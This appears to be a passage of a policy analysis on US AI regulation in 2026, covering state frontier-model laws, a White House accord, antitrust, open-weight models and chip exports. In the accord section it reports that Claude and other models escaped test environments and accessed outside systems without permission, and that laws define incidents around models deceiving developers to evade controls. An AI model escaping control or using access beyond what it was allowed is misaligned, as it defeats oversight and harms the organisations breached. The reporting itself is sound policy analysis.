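The proposal matters more than most outlines because Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. From January they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee, where he has led the Senate's preemption efforts. House Democrats, joined by Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, have already introduced a bill to forbid federal preemption of state AI laws. A plain moratorium is therefore very unlikely to pass in the next two years.

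A federal minimum won't pass easily either. Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump, who wants state laws overridden, can veto the bill. Democrats also aren't united against every kind of preemption, since Trahan, Peters and Subramanyam all sponsored the FRONTIER Act. A deal would probably have to resemble that bill, with federal duties strong enough to satisfy Democrats and a broad enough override of state laws that Trump would sign it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Without a deal, those laws stay in force, and OpenAI's plan to persuade states to copy one another becomes the industry's most practical route to a single rule.

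## Safety duties for the developers of the most capable models

A deal in Congress depends partly on which safety duties the largest developers will accept, and they accept some much more readily than others. Suppose a company has trained a model that might help someone make a dangerous virus. A law could require the company to publish a safety policy explaining how it tests for such abilities and what it does when it finds them. It could also require the company to tell officials when a model has caused harm or escaped control, or require an outside audit of whether the company follows its policy. Or it could forbid the company to release the model until a government agency approves it.

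A developer that only has to publish a safety policy still decides what is safe enough. An auditor can embarrass the developer but usually can't stop a release, whereas an agency that must approve releases can. Companies tend to resist a duty more strongly when it takes more of the decision away from them.

### What the developers accept

Most of the largest developers accept a duty to publish safety policies because they already publish them. Anthropic told California legislators in 2025 that a state bill would "formalize practices" that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But Google objected to "overly broad" disclosure rules that might expose trade secrets in its March 2025 comments to the White House. That July, Meta refused to sign the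 European Union's voluntary code for AI developers, which includes a chapter on safety frameworks, and xAI signed only that chapter.

Companies object more to the deadlines and definitions in incident-reporting rules than to the duty to report. OpenAI accepted a national reporting duty when it asked Congress to copy the provisions that the state frontier-model laws share.

The industry is more divided over audits. Anthropic wants federal law to include independent safety tests, and the Great American AI Act would have required audits, but trade associations have fought state bills with audit requirements.

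OpenAI has changed its position twice on whether the government should approve AI models before release. Sam Altman suggested a federal licensing agency to a Senate committee in 2023. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for the American lead in AI. By June 2026 OpenAI wanted federal testing before release, though this amounts to approval only if the government can act on a bad result. Anthropic accepts that the federal government should be able to block a release.

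The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. In August 2026 it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House and produced a voluntary framework for frontier models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

### California's SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, drew on their June 2025 report for a narrower bill, SB 53.

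Legislators narrowed it further that summer. They dropped the independent audits that would have begun in 2030, although the experts had stressed independent evaluation. They raised the annual revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so the act does not protect outside specialists whom developers hire to test models for dangers.

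The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that these changes were meant "to address opposition concerns", but did not link each change to a particular company. The opponents included Chamber of Progress, whose partners have included OpenAI, and BSA, whose members include Microsoft. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. In a joint letter, they asked for 60 days to fix a violation before any penalty, and for penalties only when a failure was material. They also wanted more flexibility on the 15-day deadline for incident reports, because a company may not know all the facts by then. They objected to having to explain redactions and to special whistleblower rules for one industry.

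The associations got almost none of this. Their main gains had come earlier, when legislators removed the audits and cut the penalties.

OpenAI instead asked California, in an August 2025 letter to Newsom, to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The signed act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has a narrower provision. State officials may let a developer follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead of California's if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. The act gives no such credit for signing the European code.

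Anthropic asked the legislature to pass the bill. In its letter, it described the narrowed version, which did not require audits, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The letter is therefore good evidence that Anthropic accepts compulsory disclosure, but little evidence of whether it would have backed the earlier draft.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The act requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects, including cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators, but it sets no standard for any of them. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises. A company that promises to test whether each model could help someone make biological weapons breaks the law if it skips a test, but it would be hard to catch a company in a violation if it had promised only to consider such tests where appropriate. The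 maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, since the category starts at $500 million.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislators started with a much stricter bill. State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act, in March 2025, and Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. The bill would have required developers to have an independent audit every year and publish the auditor's report. It would also have barred them from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage.

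The developer would have judged the risk itself, and no agency would have examined or approved the model before release. The attorney general could have sued if the developer's judgment was unreasonable. This would have given the state a legal basis for acting against a dangerous release, which SB 53 does not provide.

The original penalties were up to 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models for a first violation, and up to 15 percent for later ones. An amended version from the New York State Senate replaced these with flat maximums of $10 million and $30 million. The change doubled the maximum first penalty from $5 million to $10 million for a developer that had spent $100 million on training, but cut it from $50 million to $10 million for one that had spent $1 billion.

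The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its definitions were too broad and that multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations would endanger smaller companies. The second complaint was weak, because the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute.

Other opponents asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. They included NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz that was particularly active against the bill, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator supported the push for a veto. Alphabet and Meta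 concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like RAISE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reported that universities were part of the campaign against the bill and that advertisements opposing it may have reached more than two million people. But more than 150 parents wrote to Hochul asking her to sign the bill unchanged.

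After the legislature passes a bill, New York's governor can agree to sign it on condition that lawmakers later pass a second bill amending it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains this unusual practice, known as "chapter amendments". The amendments can be small or can replace nearly the whole bill. Industry groups that lost in the legislature could therefore lobby the governor for changes.

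In December Hochul sent back the RAISE Act with its entire text replaced by language nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Her version cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for any violation. The American Prospect noted that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC, the city's technology association, had recently held fundraisers for her.

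The fundraisers don't show that Hochul did as the industry asked. Her rewrite went beyond what Tech:NYC had sought, and the association had even preferred some of the RAISE language, according to sources in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Hochul explained the rewrite by saying that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Clark made a similar criticism, and some of the definitions were loose. But a lack of specificity is a better reason to tighten the text than to remove the ban on unsafe releases.

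The sponsors won some provisions back before Hochul signed the bill on December 19. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, which may discourage the vague promises that California's wording allows. The sponsors lost the ban on unsafe releases and the threshold based on computing costs, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The article does not list audits among the losses, so the sponsors had probably given up audits before the bill passed in June.

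Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the office, name its main owners and pay a share of the office's costs before it may operate a frontier model in New York. This is somewhat like a licence requirement, except that the office doesn't examine the model. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

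| | SB 53, earlier draft | SB 53, signed | RAISE, as introduced | RAISE, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest duties begin at | $100 million revenue | $500 million revenue | $100 million spent on training compute | $500 million revenue |
| Outside audit | From 2030 | None | Every year | None |
| Ban on unsafe release | None | None | Yes | None |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
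| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | 5% of compute cost, then 15% | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on risk | Employees and contractors | None |

Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". Bores instead saw SB 53 as "merely a first step" for other states to exceed. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the New York law while asking for a federal one. According to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was meanwhile helping to fund a campaign against Bores's run for Congress.

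### The White House Accord

By September 2026, AI models had begun to cause the kinds of incidents that the state laws were meant to make public. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

SB 53 probably did not require the companies to report most of these cases. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, except when a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Legislators had narrowed some categories in 2025 to incidents that cause actual harm. The original RAISE Act would have covered more, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and any critical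 failure of technical controls, if either showed an increased risk of critical harm. An unauthorised intrusion by a model could well have met that test. New York's final law uses California's definition, so its faster deadline would apply to few of these cases.

The federal government responded with a promise from the companies. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six executives met at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Brockman signed for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

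The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
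- An external auditor or evaluator that checks the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. On paper, the agreement goes further than either state law because it includes the outside audits that legislators removed from SB 53. Google and Meta belong to CCIA, one of the associations that opposed SB 53, so they have now voluntarily promised something that the industry resisted as a legal duty.

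The promise has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. The accord sets no penalty for breaking it, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). A company could therefore receive a bad evaluation and release its model without telling anyone. The accord mentions that laws might eventually follow, but doesn't commit the signatories to support one.

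State law could supply part of what is missing. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a signatory wrote the accord's audits into its framework and then skipped them, California could fine it up to $1 million. If federal law preempted SB 53 without replacing it, California would also lose the power to impose that fine.

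Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei's description fits the accord's text better, because a company can publicly accept responsibility without giving anyone the means to hold it to account.

### Antitrust and agreements to slow down

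A developer that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to one that doesn't. The companies could solve this by agreeing to delay together, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and safety isn't a general defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

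Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Each position makes sense for a different kind of cooperation. Companies are unlikely to break antitrust law by telling each other about a new way to trick a model into giving dangerous advice. Agreeing not to release any model above a certain level of ability is legally much riskier, because it limits what they offer customers.

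On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The claim will be hard to prove because courts require evidence of an actual agreement, and several executives saying similar things in public is usually not enough. The companies also hadn't visibly slowed down, and OpenAI presented a large set of new products on the day of the accord.

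The suit still strengthens Amodei's case for legal protection, and it shows that the form of the waiver matters, because private customers can bring antitrust claims as well as the government. A letter from the Justice Department promising not to prosecute would not have stopped these subscribers. Congress could block such suits with an exemption, like the one it passed in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. The White House accord doesn't offer that protection, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that federal officials had tacitly approved it.

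The case against a waiver is that companies could use safety meetings to fix prices, share business plans or hold back features that customers want. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results, but it would be less reassuring to companies that wanted to agree on a pause.

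OpenAI has since proposed an agreement of that riskier kind. On November 30, Altman and Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They proposed measuring ability by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

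Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push developers toward reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks.

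The two companies now agree that some shared limit is worth discussing, but not on how to measure it. OpenAI's proposal also makes Altman's earlier view of antitrust harder to maintain. Developers can do a lot of safety work without an antitrust waiver, but they would most need one to agree on binding limits on one another's products.

### Do large developers want rules that burden their rivals?

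David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* means that an industry, or part of it, shapes regulation to serve its own interests. On this theory, a large developer exaggerates the dangers of AI so that the government will impose costs that only large developers can afford. Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

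The texts mostly support Amodei, though smaller companies aren't fully exempt. Under SB 53, any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report critical incidents, whatever its revenue. It must also publish a short notice for each new frontier model, with facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. An employee could write the notice in an afternoon. Only companies with revenue above $500 million must produce safety frameworks, summaries of risk assessments and confidential reports on models in internal use.

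Amendments also moved the thresholds in favour of smaller companies. California raised its revenue threshold fivefold. New York replaced its threshold based on spending on computing power with one based on revenue. A developer that has raised billions from investors but sells little would therefore avoid the heavier duties, even if it trained one of the world's most capable models. Safe Superintelligence, for example, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by mid-2025 without selling a product.

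The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed SB 53 and objected that it left out small developers whose models could be just as dangerous, giving the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Anthropic's letter praised the exemption. The associations' point about risk is reasonable, and the governor's experts had made it too, but covering small developers would also have extended the law to the smaller rivals of Google and Meta. The associations may simply have wanted to make the bill harder to pass, since a law that covered startups would have had more opponents.

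A stronger version of the charge concerns rivals of similar size. Anthropic wrote that without SB 53, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete, and that the law would create "a level playing field". Anthropic benefits from this because it already publishes much of what the law requires. But the law also stops companies from gaining an advantage by disclosing less, as its supporters say. Anthropic's interest in the law is a reason to check its claims about it, and those claims hold up fairly well.

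Smaller developers have a stronger complaint about who writes the rules. Nolan reported that smaller labs objected when Washington kept its August 2026 voluntary framework private. They can't easily prepare for standards they haven't seen. The accord raises a similar problem, because six of the industry's largest companies meet regularly under it to set safety standards. If Congress later turns those standards into law, those companies will already comply with them.

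The computing-power threshold may also exempt models from large developers. Kaplan wrote in his December post that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both count later fine-tuning as well as original training. If his figures do too, most of those Claude models are not frontier models under either law, and Anthropic has no legal duty to publish transparency reports when it releases them. It publishes such reports anyway, but SB 53 was supposed to make disclosure compulsory. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027 whether the legislature should change the definition of a frontier model.

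## Openly released models and chip exports

State safety laws mostly assume that a developer controls its model after release and can watch for misuse, fix faults and report incidents. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of that control, because anyone with enough computing power can then run the model privately. Meta, Nvidia, IBM and many other companies want the federal government not to restrict such releases. Nvidia also wants to sell more chips to China, which Anthropic opposes.

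Companies lobby on the two questions together because both turn on whether spreading American technology strengthens the United States against China or weakens it.

### What a developer gives up

A trained model is mostly a file of billions of numbers, called weights. The developer of a *closed* model keeps the file on its own servers and sells access, so it can log requests, refuse some, ban users or fix the model for everyone at once. The developer of an *open-weight* model lets anyone download the file.

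Open-weight models differ from open-source software, whose code a programmer can read line by line. Nobody can work out what a model will do just by reading its weights, and most developers of open-weight models don't publish the training data or code that others would need to rebuild them. Licences can also be restrictive. Meta's licence for its Llama models required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission to use them.

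A hacker who wants a closed model's help to break into a hospital's network has to get past the developer's filters, and the developer may notice and cut her off. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have downloaded. The hacker can retrain her copy until it stops refusing, then use it with nobody watching. The hospital's security staff can do the same with theirs, and test their defences without sending confidential details to an outside company.

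### The argument about China

Nvidia and the companies that favour open models argue roughly as follows:

1. People abroad will use advanced AI whatever Washington does, so those who can't get American chips and models will use Chinese ones.
2. Users become tied to what they adopt, because they build software and skills around it.
3. Wide use benefits the United States, since chip sales pay for research and outside developers improve open models.
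4. China gains less from buying American technology than it would from having to replace it.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the senators who want tighter chip controls start from different premises:

1. The most capable models could give a government lasting military superiority or let it repress its people far more thoroughly.
2. Building such models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and China can't yet make enough good ones.
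3. Selling chips to China therefore relieves its worst shortage.
4. China will try to replace American chips anyway, so selling to it doesn't buy lasting dependence.
5. The United States can enforce its limits well enough to slow China down.

The two sides mostly disagree about facts, especially how soon China could replace American chips and whether buying them would delay its efforts. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the brokerage Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market to fall from roughly 40 percent in 2025 to around 8 percent by the end of 2026, while Huawei's reaches about 50 percent. Nvidia can cite this as proof that export limits gave Huawei the market, but Bernstein expects the drop even though the United States loosened its limits in January 2026, partly because Beijing has steered buyers toward domestic suppliers.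 Selling China more American chips probably won't make it much more dependent on them, because its government is determined to avoid that.

Smuggling is evidence that China still has a shortage of chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Buyers would be unlikely to smuggle chips if Huawei could supply equally good ones in the same quantities. The estimate also weakens Amodei's case for export controls, because smuggling on this scale means the controls slow China less than their supporters hope.

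The case for export limits differs between chips and open models, so a person can consistently want tight limits on chips and few on open models. A chip sold to a Chinese buyer is no longer available to an American one, and the US government can stop further shipments. Model weights cost almost nothing to copy, so an American open-weight model reaches Chinese developers as soon as it reaches anyone else. China also already gives good models away, which makes it more plausible that foreign users would switch to Chinese models if American ones were restricted. The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, found in November 2025 that the United States and China each had about 20 labs releasing high-quality models, but that many of the American ones were smaller, had more restrictive licences and had far less impact.

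### Open models before 2026

Companies that released open models lobbied at first over exemptions and liability. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have left the original developer responsible for copies that others modified for $10 million or less. Anyone who spent more would have become responsible instead. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, partly because a developer that publishes weights can't foresee or prevent everything others do with them. Supporters could reply that developers know others will remove the safeguards, and are usually the only ones who can afford to test for the consequences before release. SB 53 dropped this liability but doesn't exempt open-weight models from its disclosure rules.

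The companies had early success in Washington. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted published weights. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in July its AI Action Plan encouraged open models. IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, had asked the White House for such support. Andreessen Horowitz lobbied on open-source AI and the annual defense bill in the third quarter of 2025, according to a company filing reported by Axios.

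Meta, the best-known advocate of open release, began to move away from it. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" as AI became more capable. In April 2026 the company launched a new model, Muse Spark, without releasing its weights.

In its March 2025 comments to the White House, OpenAI called the Chinese developer DeepSeek "state-controlled" and suggested that the United States and its allies ban some Chinese models. That August, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019.

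### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that ranked above most American ones, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). The Trump administration was soon reported to be reviving a push to ban Chinese models, which many American startups use to build products. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 startups, said a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

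Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published by 25 companies and groups on July 24, urges policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models. The first signers included Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Andreessen Horowitz and the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that Andreessen Horowitz backs.

The signers compared open weights with open-source software, which now underlies most of the internet. They argued that open models cost less, let customers keep control of their data and prevent a few companies from capturing the gains from AI, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They conceded "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of published weights and can't easily trace or reverse modified versions. But they said attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders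 need similarly capable models. They added that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

This is a good argument against banning open models in general, but a weaker one for releasing every model, because defenders can also use a closed model if its developer lets them. Whether open release helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on the danger. A company can patch a software flaw within days of finding it, but protecting people against a new virus takes much longer.

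The letter did not mention China, although Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, described it as a warning that restrictions would drive users to Chinese AI. That argument does not fit well with the dispute that prompted the letter, because a ban on Chinese models in the United States would push American users toward American models, at least at first. Restrictions on American open models, however, would have the effect Chow described.

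OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not on the letter's first list of signers. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that these leaders in closed models would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI had signed by the next day. The letter had 235 signers by August 2, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Microsoft lists Amazon and AMD among them.

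Some supporters of open models accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated one. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote that open models without dangerous capabilities are a "public good" and that a ban would not address his main worry, an authoritarian government building more powerful AI than the United States has. That worry doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights or American businesses use them.

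Dario Amodei asked for tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models, rather than a ban on open models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*. The same test could be much harder for open models to pass. If a closed model and an open one could both give instructions for making a dangerous toxin, the closed model's developer could pass by showing that its filters block the relevant questions. The open model's developer can't rely on filters that users can remove, so it would have to remove that knowledge from the model or withhold the weights. Amodei's proposal could therefore stop the release of the most capable open models without banning open models outright. He would presumably regard that as the purpose of the test, since he also wrote that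 guardrails are hard to apply to open models.

Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. The signers of the letter replied that distillation is a common and mostly legitimate technique, and that "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" should deal with unlawful cases. Both sides accept action against theft but disagree about how much ordinary research a rule against it might also restrict.

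### Nvidia's campaign and the decisions on sales

Nvidia has repeatedly had to defend its sales to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits. The government reversed that decision in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the president. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China.

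In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department reviews exports of the H200 and AMD's MI325X case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Exporters must submit the chips to outside testing, check their customers and keep Chinese volumes within a 50 percent cap. The government also takes 25 percent. It collects this as an import duty when chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

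Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, remained off limits. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve sales to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. He directed part of it through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he is a longtime board member. The association also represents other chip companies, so the figure does not measure Nvidia's own spending. CBS News' sources said he spoke several times a day with officials, including Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

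Anthropic has been Nvidia's most prominent opponent among American AI companies. In March 2025 it asked the White House to tighten chip controls, and in April it described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales", and Huang said in May that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison goes too far, since companies use the same chips to recommend videos and design drugs, but he was right about smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang conceded to senators on December 3 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

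### The bills

Members of Congress who distrusted the administration's decisions tried to write limits into law. Four bills matter most:

| Bill | What it would do | Status on December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make US chipmakers serve American buyers before foreign ones | Left out of the defense bill in December 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress more oversight of licences | In the House's final defense bill |
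| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check where exported chips are | In the House's final defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Tighten limits on sales of chipmaking equipment to China | In the House's final defense bill |

The Senate's version of the 2025 defense bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer chips to Americans first. Nvidia argued that the act would solve a problem that didn't exist, because the company never deprived American customers in order to serve foreign ones. Supporters could answer that the act would then cost Nvidia little, but Nvidia had some reason to object, because the requirement could delay every foreign order, including those from friendly countries. Nvidia's lobbying, with the White House's support, got the measure removed, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

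Large cloud companies, by contrast, supported the GAIN AI Act. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft did so publicly and that officials from Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff that they supported it too. Anthropic also backed the bill, which Axios found in the company's lobbying report.

AMD has mostly sided with Nvidia. It lobbied on the Chip Security Act in 2025, though its filing doesn't show what position it took. Nvidia has warned that building tracking or shutdown features into chips would give hackers a way to break into them. This is a stronger objection to a remote "kill switch" than to a location check, which could be as simple as timing how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a known place.

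In September 2026, Politico reported that AMD and Nvidia were pressing the White House and senior Commerce officials to remove or soften the chip provisions in the next defense bill, according to Mills. Both companies argued that broad restrictions would speed up China's own chip industry and cause American companies to lose a large market.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent restricted chips that they couldn't buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia without importing any.

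A rule that took effect on November 19 closed most of this gap. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China or with a Chinese parent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of computing power. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Frontier developers train on many times that number, while a small Chinese firm that rents a few dozen chips stays well below it. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's chips between two linked buildings.

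Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported by AIAIAI.FYI.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, though exporters must report the transactions. Microsoft could therefore equip its data center in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one. American cloud companies would still face the separate limit on renting to Chinese customers, but the rule should help them against local rivals.

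The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually say publicly that others wrote their rules. The wording suggests that Nvidia's close contacts at Commerce mattered less once other departments took over.

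### The pending defense bill

The Senate had already added the AI OVERWATCH Act to its defense bill by mid-July, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. Nvidia's position then worsened because of a US criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, helped smuggle Nvidia products to China, which Megaspeed denies. Lawmakers also questioned Huang about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

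At the December 3 hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut".

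*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the three chip bills needed. The Business Times reports that new criticism of Huang moved lawmakers to back the package, but also that Scott approved it before the hearing began. The hearing therefore can't have won him over, though the wider investigation may have.
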